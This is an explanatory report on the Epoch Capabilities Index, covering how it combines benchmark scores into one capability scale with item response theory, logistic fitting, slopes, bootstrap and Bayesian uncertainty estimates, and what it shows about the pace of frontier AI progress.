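# The Epoch Capabilities Index and its estimates of how fast frontier AI improves

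## What the index is and the problem it was built to solve

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a scale for the general capability of AI models. Epoch AI, a research institute that gathers data on AI progress, computes it by combining each model's scores on many different tests into a single number. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had scored 174, above the previous record of 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

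A model's score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 only to put the numbers in a convenient range. Fable 5.2 scores 174, so on this scale its 24-point lead over GPT-5 is slightly larger than GPT-5's 20-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks. A model that excels in one narrow field can therefore get a low score. A high score also does not show that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

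In this report, a model is a trained AI system that a developer released under a given name on a given date. Epoch scores the March 2023 and June 2023 releases of GPT-4 as separate models, for example. Almost all the models in the index are large language models, which read and write text.

A model is on the frontier if it had the highest ECI of any model on the day it came out. According to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 held the top place for roughly a year after March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A strong model can miss the frontier if a higher-scoring one came out first. In scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July of that year, has 161.6 points, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 162.5 in June.

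A reasoning model is one trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024, and Epoch finds that frontier models have improved faster since then.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a model gets a score between 0% and 100%. For example, GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The OTIS Mock AIME contains practice problems for an American high-school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of much harder mathematics problems. Researchers use benchmarks because everyone can run the same tasks and compare the results.

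Once good models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes between them. This is known as saturation. Epoch AI estimates that it usually takes one to three years, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that it can take only months. A saturated benchmark can still distinguish between weaker models, but those are not the ones people most want to compare.

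The same problem occurs at the bottom of the range. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first two language models, GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath even though GPT-2 is substantially more capable. In Epoch's 2025 data, even the November 2024 version of GPT-4o has a score that rounds to 0%. A chart of FrontierMath scores alone would therefore be almost flat from GPT-2 in 2019, through GPT-4 in 2023, to late 2024, although the models clearly improved over that period.

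The same data show how little any one test covers. The table lists seven models' scores on the three mathematics benchmarks, along with the ECI Epoch gave each model in 2025. A dash marks a score missing from the data.

| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70% | – | – | 117 |
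| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | – | 7% | 1% | 130 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 91% | 7% | – | 126 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | – | 6% | 0% | 129 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (with extended thinking) | February 2025 | – | 58% | 3% | 139 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Each column gives a different picture of AI progress. Someone who looked only at GSM8K would see GPT-4 at 92% in early 2023 and conclude that there was little left to gain. On the mock AIME, scores stay below 10% for the 2023 models and most of the 2024 models, then climb to 87% within about a year. FrontierMath scores are close to zero until 2025. These columns cover models from the same few years, and several models have scores in more than one column.

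Part of the sharp rise in mock AIME scores comes from the test itself. When a model is far too weak for a benchmark, improvement barely changes its score. Once the model is in range, the same amount of improvement raises the score a lot, and near the top it again has little effect. Steady progress would therefore appear on a single benchmark as a standstill, then a surge, then another standstill. We would expect a surge in one test's scores whether AI progress was speeding up or slowing down, so the surge doesn't show which is happening.

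Replacing a saturated benchmark with a harder one makes it possible to measure new models, but it restarts the record and can leave old and new models with no test in common. For example, Llama 2 70B scored 70% on GSM8K and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% on the mock AIME, but these data include no test that both models took. Comparing the two percentages directly would rank the older model higher, which is clearly wrong, and the scores alone can't show how much better the newer model is.

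### The idea borrowed from school exams

Examiners have long faced this problem. Suppose Ana gets 80% on one mathematics exam and Ben gets 60% on another. Without knowing how the exams compare in difficulty, we can't tell who is better at mathematics. Now suppose a group of other pupils took both exams and averaged 90% on Ana's and 40% on Ben's. Ben's exam was evidently much harder. Ana scored below the group's average on her exam and Ben scored above it on his, so Ben is probably the stronger pupil, even though they took different exams.

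Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that turn this kind of reasoning into a calculation. The models use the full record of answers to estimate every test-taker's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time. Epoch AI's *Methodology* introduces IRT as a way to compare students who took exams of different difficulty. Truong and Koyejo (2025) argue in *AI Measurement Science* that AI benchmarks are tests in the same sense as school and psychological tests, so the same methods apply to them directly.

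In the table, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini took both tests, and each scored above 90% on GSM8K and below 10% on the mock AIME. The mock AIME is therefore far harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% on it, while Llama 2 70B scored below both GPT models on the easier test, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet is well ahead of Llama 2 70B. The index puts them 22 points apart. Epoch compares all the models and benchmarks at once in this way, using an S-shaped equation that predicts a model's score from its capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

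Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes model capability and benchmark difficulty in terms of each other: capable models do well on difficult benchmarks, and difficult benchmarks are those on which capable models do badly. Epoch therefore estimates both together, as one would solve two equations with two unknowns, by finding the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the models' actual scores. The fit requires overlap, because if no model had scores in both of two groups of benchmarks, nothing would connect the groups. Partly for this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, and the index also requires at least four.

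The parallel with exams is inexact because Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one item and uses the percentage score. The textbook form of IRT that Truong and Koyejo set out works with single questions, each marked right or wrong. Epoch's approach lets it build the index from published results, without rerunning all the models or asking users to vote on their answers. But the index loses the pattern of which questions a model got right, which might be quite informative.

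The calculation doesn't use models' release dates or the amount of computing power used to train them. Any rise in scores over time therefore comes from the benchmark results and the way the fit combines them, not from a trend built into the method. This is an advantage because the index is mainly used to measure trends.

The larger assumption is that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false as a description of AI models, but defend it as the simplest thing to try first. Epoch's main evidence for it is that benchmarks tend to rank models in a similar order. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

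These figures are high, but a sample that mixes weak and strong models will produce high correlations almost regardless of what the tests measure, because newer models tend to beat older ones at nearly everything. A single number probably leaves out little when comparing models released years apart. It leaves out more when comparing two rivals released in the same month, since one may be better at programming and the other at reading images.

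### Origin, funding and ownership

Epoch AI introduced the index in October 2025 because individual benchmarks were saturating, according to its *Epoch impact report 2025*. An early version used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. The research paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, followed late in the year and used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method is meant to translate between benchmarks, much as the Rosetta Stone's parallel texts let scholars translate between scripts.

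Three of the paper's authors, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and David Atanasov, worked at Epoch. The other two, Samuel Albanie and Rohin Shah, worked at Google DeepMind, which also paid for the research. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index names DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team as the partner and says the index is an independent product to which Epoch has full rights.

Readers may reasonably be concerned about this, since the index ranks Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The concern is smaller because Epoch, not Google DeepMind, chooses the benchmarks, and because Epoch publishes the code, so an outsider who suspects bias can rerun the calculation with other choices.

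The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks, listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and Epoch reports scores for 264 models released from 2023 onwards. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14, most of which are older tests such as GSM8K. Recent additions include MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, and EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from experience.

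The index needs additions like these to keep working, because combining benchmarks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. If the best models scored near 100% on every test in the collection, the fit would have hardly any evidence about how far apart they were. The old, easy benchmarks also have to stay, because they place the models of 2023 on the same scale as those of 2026.

### METR's time horizon

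Another measure of general progress comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. Its time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a person would typically need. At that rate, a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. Unlike an ECI score, a time horizon has a plain meaning, but it is based on a much narrower range of tasks. METR's time horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks that feed the index, so agreement between the two measures is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

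## How capability, difficulty and slope are fitted together

Epoch's method describes each model by one number, its capability, and each benchmark by two, its difficulty and its slope. Ho and colleagues predict the score of a model m on a benchmark b with the equation

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b (alpha) determines how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as capability grows. The index uses the same equation, and a model's ECI is its capability in different units.

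The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. The function converts any number into one between 0 and 1, the range needed for a percentage score. For example, σ(1) is 0.73, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(4) is 0.98, while σ(−1) is 0.27 and σ(−2) is 0.12. Its graph is an S-shaped curve that is steepest at x = 0 and almost flat far to either side.

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, C_m − D_b is zero, so the predicted score is σ(0) = 1/(1 + 1) = 50% whatever the slope. A benchmark's difficulty is therefore the capability at which a model should score 50% on it. The 50% level is the midpoint of the curve, not a pass mark.

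Ho and colleagues started by assuming that scores rise in a straight line with capability, except that a model gets 0% when the benchmark is far too hard for it and 100% when it is far too easy. They expected the two bends to be gradual in practice, and rounding them off produces an S. They also cite work by David Owen, who found that scores on many benchmarks follow roughly this shape as developers use more computing power.

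Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales benchmark scores so that random guessing counts as 0%. On a test with four options per question, guessing gets about 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% counts as 50%. Epoch AI makes a similar correction to the maximum score for benchmarks with known errors. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its Tiers 1–3. If a perfect model could get only 57% on it, a raw score of 28.5% should count as 50%.

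Another way to handle guessing in item response theory is to add a parameter for each question that represents the chance that a very weak model gets it right. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets out this version of the equation. Epoch's correction is cruder, but it requires estimating fewer numbers.

### Comparing two models that share no test

The equation connects models even if they didn't all take the same tests. This invented example has three models and three benchmarks, called Easy, Middle and Hard. A dash marks a test that the model didn't take.

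| Model | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 27% | – |
| B | – | 73% | 12% |
| C | – | – | 50% |

In the simple case where every slope is 1, a score equals σ(C − D). C − D is then the log-odds of the score, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 88% has log-odds of about 2, 73% about 1, 50% exactly 0, 27% about −1 and 12% about −2.

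Let Easy have a difficulty of 0. Model A scored 88% on Easy, so A's capability is 2 above Easy's difficulty, at 2. A scored 27% on Middle, so Middle's difficulty is 1 above A's capability, at 3. Model B scored 73% on Middle, so B's capability is 1 above Middle's difficulty, at 4. B scored 12% on Hard, so Hard's difficulty is 2 above B's capability, at 6. Model C scored 50% on Hard, so C's capability equals Hard's difficulty, also 6.

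C is therefore 4 units ahead of A, although they have no test in common. We can also use the same numbers to estimate the missing scores, shown as dashes. For example, A should score about 2% on Hard, and C should score about 95% on Middle and nearly 100% on Easy.

The comparison between A and C also depends on B's scores. Suppose B had scored 17% on Hard instead of 12%, which a few lucky answers could cause. Hard's estimated difficulty would fall to about 5.6, C's estimated capability would fall with it, and C's lead over A would shrink to 3.6, even though neither model had changed. When only one model connects two tests, any error in its scores directly affects the result. In the real data, several models usually connect two benchmarks, so their errors partly cancel out.

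### What the slope does

The positions in the example depend on the assumption that all the slopes were 1. If Middle had a slope of 2, A's score of 27% would place Middle only half a unit above A, and B's score of 73% would place B only half a unit above Middle. The same five scores would then put A at 2, B at 3 and C at 5. The order of the models would be the same, but C's lead over A would be 3 units instead of 4. The slopes therefore affect any estimate of the speed of progress, because such estimates are based on distances on the scale.

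Statisticians call the version with equal slopes the one-parameter or Rasch model, and the version with a separate slope for each item the two-parameter model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared them on eight safety benchmarks, counting each prompt as an item and each safe response as a correct answer. The slopes differed by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight. Those slopes were for single prompts, but whole benchmarks also differ considerably in slope.

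Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

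The last row follows from the equation. For the expected score to rise from 20% to 80%, its log-odds must rise from −1.39 to 1.39, so α(C − D) must rise by 2.77. Dividing 2.77 by the slope gives 35 ECI points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI. Near the middle of the curve, each extra ECI point raises the expected score by about a quarter of the slope, or 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI.

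ARC-AGI therefore separates models close to 145 better than WeirdML does, but is worse at separating models far from it. Models at 120 and 130 should score about 12% and 23% on WeirdML. On ARC-AGI they should score less than 1% and about 4%, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. Epoch AI points out that a steep curve also means a benchmark will probably saturate quickly.

The slope depends largely on how much the tasks within a benchmark differ in difficulty. Suppose someone merged Easy and Hard from the example into one test, with equal numbers of questions from each. Model A would get 88% of the easy half and 2% of the hard half, or 45% overall. B would get 55% and C 75%. On Middle, the three models' expected scores are 27%, 73% and 95%. Both tests have a difficulty of 3, but scores on the merged test rise much more slowly with capability because its questions vary more in difficulty.

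This creates a trade-off for benchmark designers. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a 1,000-question test. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test measures models near that level very precisely but gives little information about others. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models, but the results are noisier because few questions are useful for any one model.

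To estimate a test's slope, the fit needs models that other tests have already placed roughly in relation to each other. Epoch AI's 2025 scores allow a rough check with GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Llama 2 7B, with an ECI of 98.4, scored 17%, and Llama 2 70B, with an ECI of 116.8, scored 70%. The log-odds rise by 2.43 over 18.4 ECI points, so the slope is about 0.13 per point. The curve through these two scores crosses 50% at an ECI of about 110.

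That curve predicts 54% for LLaMA-65B, which scored 54%, and 88% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 92%. These close matches are partly expected, because the GSM8K scores had already helped to determine the models' ECIs. The curve fails badly for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a very small model specialised in programming. Its ECI of 84.5 implies a score of about 3%, but it scored 35%. This failure is more informative than the matches, because it shows that the model's single capability number doesn't reflect how good it is at arithmetic, even with its own GSM8K score in the fit.

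### The original fit

No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces every real score exactly. If model C from the example were also tested on Middle and scored 60% instead of the expected 95%, its two scores would imply different capabilities, and the fit would have to be a compromise.

The paper covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which makes 255 numbers. Ho and colleagues fixed two of them in advance, for reasons explained below, and estimated the other 253 from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per number. The scores cover only a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, and the average model had about seven scores.

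Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used the same set-up for every model. Others came from outside sources, which often used different prompts or software tools for different models. Ho and colleagues left out systems built specially for one benchmark, such as the many programs that give a model extra tools to raise its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Such systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks, and their scores on the one they were built for would make them look more capable than they are.

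The fit uses least squares. It looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, across all known scores. Squaring makes one miss of 20 percentage points count as much as four misses of 10. The search starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and usually takes a few seconds.

Least squares also works for scores of 0% and 100%, which have no finite log-odds. But if a model gets 100% on all its tests, raising its estimated capability always brings the prediction slightly closer to 100%, so the best-fitting capability is infinitely high. Ho and colleagues therefore added an L2 penalty, which grows with the square of the fitted numbers, and set its strength at 0.1. The fit then produces an extreme value only if that value clearly improves the predictions.

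Slopes need this kind of restraint too, because a few chance results can make an item look much steeper than it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* selected the 25 items with the steepest slopes on a benchmark and checked how steep they remained across random splits of the data. Without restraint, the items kept only 28% of their slope on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of how models respond to harmful requests. Assumptions that favoured moderate slopes raised those figures to 68% and 76%. This result shows why some restraint is sensible, but not that 0.1 was the right strength for Epoch's data.

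The minimum of four benchmarks per model serves a similar purpose. Epoch has since made it stricter by requiring at least four of a model's scores to lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's capability.

Ordinary least squares gives a five-point error the same weight everywhere on the curve. *A benchmark is a sensor*, which used Epoch's public code, found that the S-curve fits the benchmarks it examined fairly well, but that real scores scatter less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. A small error near the ends is therefore stronger evidence against the fitted numbers than the same error at 50%. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describe the method Epoch now uses instead, which accounts for this difference in scatter and gives a range of plausible values for each number.

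### Why two numbers have to be fixed

Even perfect data would leave the scale partly undetermined, because the predicted scores depend only on α(C − D). Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty in the example moves A to 102 and Easy to 100. A is still 2 above Easy, so the expected score is still 88%. Ho and colleagues call this an additive shift.

The units are equally arbitrary. If we multiply all the capabilities and difficulties by 10, A is 20 above Easy. If we also reduce all the slopes from 1 to 0.1, α(C − D) is still 2 and every predicted score stays the same. In general, kα, C/k and D/k fit the scores exactly as well as α, C and D, where k is any number except zero. A negative k would turn the scale upside down, with the best models at the bottom.

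Ho and colleagues remove both freedoms with WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning about short sentences. They fix its slope at 1, which settles the units and direction of the scale, and then shift all the capabilities and difficulties so that WinoGrande's difficulty is 0. The choice of benchmark isn't important. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses the same method on individual questions, fixing one question of median difficulty at slope 1 and difficulty 0. But the two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, determine the scale of the published index.

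With WinoGrande as the reference, a model's capability in the paper's raw units is the log-odds of its expected score on that test. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to an expected score of 83%, and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65, or 93%. WinoGrande is too easy to distinguish these models well, so the evidence for most of the difference between them comes from harder tests that the fit connects to WinoGrande through other models.

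Item response theory has the same problem, and *BRIDGE* (2026) addresses it by tying difficulty to the time people need for each task. Epoch's scale has no such link, but we can still compare distances on it. In the example, the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C whatever the units. Likewise, "twice as fast" means the same thing on any version of the scale, but a rate such as half a unit per year depends on which benchmark someone fixed.

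### How well the equation reproduces the scores

Ho and colleagues compared the predicted and actual scores on each benchmark using R², which is 1 when the predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than predicting the benchmark's average score for every model. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

These R² values are fairly high, but they leave room for large errors. If the scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an R² of 0.71 means a typical error of about 11 points, and an R² of 0.81 means about 9. The scores being predicted were also used in the fit, which makes the result look better.

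As a stricter test, Ho and colleagues divided the scores into ten parts and predicted each part from a fit to the other nine. The R² across all benchmarks was 0.86, with a typical error of about 10 points. This R² is higher than 0.71 partly because it covers all the benchmarks together, and differences in difficulty between benchmarks explain a lot of the variation. The typical error is probably the more useful figure. It is small next to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a hard test, but larger than many differences between rival models.

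Benchmarks with few scores, or with scores close together, are harder to assess. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, most models in the data scored near the bottom of the scale, so there was little variation to predict.

Some of the fit's errors vary by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, it predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, in which models work out where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on programming and Google DeepMind more on images. They also cite Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found that two components explain most of the variation in scores. The first is close to the single capability number. Burnham named the second "Claudiness" because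 it combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the single capability number with four skills and predicted scores withheld from the fit much better than the one-number version. The data also included human test-takers, which put the one-number version at a disadvantage. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on advanced science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, and no single scale can represent both. The improvement may well be smaller for AI models alone.

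The four-skill version also needed extra assumptions to give a stable answer. Its data covered only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and at first different runs produced different sets of skills. One of the added assumptions was that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last, and by more if more time has passed. That may be reasonable, but it builds some progress over time into the estimates. Ho and colleagues' equation avoids this problem because it includes neither release dates nor training compute.

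### Other curves and other data

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the S-curve by replacing it with the straight line they had started from, cut off at 0% and 100%. Both versions had 253 numbers to estimate. The straight line did very slightly better on left-out scores, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. The S-curve did slightly better on AIC and BIC, two measures of how well each version fitted the data as a whole. There is therefore no strong reason in the data to prefer either shape. They differ mostly near the ends of the range, where the straight line reaches exactly 0% or 100% and the S-curve only approaches them.

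Lowering the minimum number of benchmarks per model hardly changed most of the estimates, but it produced more models with surprisingly high or low capabilities, as one would expect when an estimate depends on two or three scores. Replacing WinoGrande with another benchmark also made little difference. In pure least squares, this would only shift and stretch the scale, but the penalty depends on the size of the numbers, so the choice of benchmark can have a small effect.

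Ho and colleagues then removed benchmarks at random and repeated the fit 100 times. The median estimate of growth in frontier capability was 0.54 raw units per year, almost the same as the 0.55 they found with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. No single benchmark seems responsible for the trend. But random removal can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. If nearly all the benchmarks favour mathematics and reasoning, for instance, a random selection will too.

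The largest change came from adding about 100 scores from before 2023, which the main analysis leaves out because so few models from those years have enough results. This lowered the estimated rate of progress from 0.55 to 0.42 units per year. The capability estimates barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 1.60 to 1.62 and GPT-5 from 2.65 to 2.61. So the lower rate seems to come mainly from averaging over a longer period that includes slower years, and much less from instability in the fit.

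In the last test, Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had reported a score on it. They compared 9 such benchmarks with 10 that none of the developers had reported, all from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be similarly difficult. Models' capabilities were on average 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the paper's rate.

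To test whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into two random groups and measured the gap between them. Gaps as large as the real one occurred fairly often, with p-values between 0.10 and 0.37 depending on which benchmark fixed the scale. The result is compatible with no effect, but with so few benchmarks the test could easily have missed a modest one. The original division of the benchmarks is also rough, since developers may report scores on tests they never trained for, or leave out scores on tests they did train for.

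## How uncertainty is estimated and why old scores move

An ECI score is an estimate, so Epoch AI publishes a range with it. On 1 September 2026, for example, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. Epoch has twice changed how it calculates these ranges. It also re-estimates every score when it adds data, so a score can change long after the model's release.

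### Error bars and bootstrap samples

Ho and colleagues based the error bars in the original paper on the loss, the total error that the fit minimizes. A model's error bar is shorter when moving its capability slightly away from the best value raises the loss more, because fewer other values then fit the scores almost as well.

Epoch later switched to the bootstrap, which imitates collecting slightly different data. The method draws items at random from the real data, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new data set of the original size. Some items can appear several times and others not at all. Repeating the whole fit on many of these data sets shows how much each score depends on the particular results included. Epoch's September analysis used 500 such data sets.

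The bootstrap works less well for a model with few scores. Any one item has about a 37% chance of being absent from a given sample, so a model with four scores loses at least three of them in about one sample in seven. That leaves one score or none from which to estimate its capability, which may partly explain why some intervals are so lopsided. In data up to December 2025 from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Meta's Llama 3-70B scores 119.1 with an interval from 94.0 to 125.1, which extends 25 points below the score but only 6 above it.

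### Why Epoch adopted a Bayesian model

Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry published the current method on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's page listing Barry's work. They say the method changed because the new uncertainty estimates are better justified and Epoch can now compare models directly.

A Bayesian model starts with a prior, which is a range of possible values for every unknown number. It then gives more weight to the values that make the observed scores likely, producing a probability for each possible capability, difficulty and slope. A 90% credible interval contains the true value with 90% probability, if the model's assumptions are right. The meaning of a 90% bootstrap interval is less direct. If researchers collected the data again many times, about 90% of the intervals made this way should contain the true value.

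The same probabilities also allow comparisons between two models. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. They say the old method didn't allow this, since the share of bootstrap samples in which one model beat another is not strictly the probability that it is better.

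### How the new model treats noise

The new model keeps the S-shaped equation for a model's expected score, which Epoch AI writes as μ (mu). Real scores scatter around μ, and Epoch describes the scatter with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Each benchmark b has its own noise level σ_b, which is unrelated to the logistic function σ. The standard deviation of a score is

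2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

When μ is 50%, the square root is one half, so the standard deviation is σ_b. It shrinks towards zero as μ approaches 0% or 100%. Epoch gets this pattern by giving the beta distribution the parameters μk and (1 − μ)k, where k = 1/(4σ_b²) − 1. The variance is then μ(1 − μ)/(k + 1), which equals 4σ_b²μ(1 − μ), and its square root is the formula above.

The table shows what this means for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, if its noise level is 0.10. The last column divides the noise by the curve's steepness at that point, to show roughly how precisely one score measures a model's capability.

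| Expected score | Standard deviation of the score | Resulting uncertainty in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 percentage points | 1.9 ECI points |
| 90% | 6 percentage points | 3.2 ECI points |
| 98% | 2.8 percentage points | 6.8 ECI points |

A score of 45% is an unremarkable half a standard deviation from a predicted 50%, but a score of 93% is almost two standard deviations from a predicted 98%. The old least-squares fit counted these five-point misses equally. A score near the top is still less informative about capability, as the last column shows, because the curve is so flat there.

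A noise level of 0.10 is far more than luck in answering questions would usually cause. For a model expected to score 50%, chance gives a standard deviation of 10 percentage points on a test of 25 independent questions, but only 2.5 points on a test of 400. The rest of the noise has to come from other sources, such as differences in how people ran the test or models that are unusually good at one kind of task.

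The beta distribution's curve can be zero or infinitely high at exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch clips extreme scores, changing any above 99.9% to 99.9% and any below 0.1% to 0.1%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

The formula shows why they would. Suppose a model gets 100% on a benchmark with a noise level of 0.10, and its expected score could be either 99% or 95%. Clipping the result at 99.99% instead of 99.9% makes the evidence for 99% over 95% about nine times stronger, although the model's answers are the same. The extra decimal place adds no real information, because a model that gets 95% of such questions right would have a 21% chance of a perfect score on a 30-question test. The objection matters most for models with many perfect scores. It should matter little for most others, because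 their remaining scores limit how far the estimate can move.

### Priors and the scale

Epoch uses flat priors for capability and difficulty, so every value between −50 and 50 on a provisional scale starts out equally likely. These limits are very wide, since with a typical slope, going from 20% to 80% on a benchmark takes only about 2.8 units. Unlike the penalty in the original fit, flat priors don't pull extreme values towards zero.

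Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors, which let benchmarks with plenty of data inform the estimates for those with little. Suppose most benchmarks have slopes within a factor of two of each other, but three scores on a new benchmark suggest a slope ten times the usual one. The model will estimate a slope much closer to the rest, because an estimate from only three scores could easily be wrong. With a hundred scores, the benchmark's own data would mostly determine the estimate. The model also estimates how widely slopes vary across benchmarks, so the data determine how strongly each slope is pulled toward the others.

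Epoch starts with a typical noise level of around 0.10 and revises it using the data. It caps noise levels at 0.5, the largest possible standard deviation for a number between 0 and 1. The prior for slopes allows only positive values, so a more capable model always has a higher expected score and the scale can't be reversed.

Two constraints replace WinoGrande as the reference, so no single benchmark defines the scale. The difficulties must add up to zero, which sets the zero point of the scale. In the earlier example, the difficulties of 0 for Easy, 3 for Middle and 6 for Hard would become −3, 0 and 3, and every model's capability would also fall by 3. The slopes must multiply to 1, which sets the size of the units.

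A sampling program draws complete sets of plausible values, normally 4,000 across four separate runs, and Epoch checks that the runs agree. Epoch then converts each set to ECI points using the two anchor models, whose scores are fixed and therefore have no interval. A model's published ECI is its average across the sets, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

### Which models and results count

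Epoch requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% after correcting for guessing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* states the rule more loosely, as four benchmark results of any size. Under the stricter rule, a model with 20 scores would not qualify if 17 were above 90%. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those near 0% or 100%.

Many models also come in several settings, such as low, medium and high reasoning effort, which control how much a model writes before it answers. When the index began, Epoch AI assigned GPT-5 at medium effort a score of 150 and gave GPT-5 mini at medium effort a separate score of 142.0. In early 2026 Epoch began to use each model's best result across all settings, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. Epoch's tables fit this account. The table with data to December 2025 lists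 GPT-5 once, at high effort, and the September table lists GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini without a setting.

Taking the best result makes sense for measuring what a model can do at its best, but it favours models tested in many settings. If two settings are equally good and chance gives each result a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the better result will be about 1.7 points too high on average. A user who runs the model at a cheaper setting may also get noticeably worse performance than its ECI suggests.

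### Why old scores move

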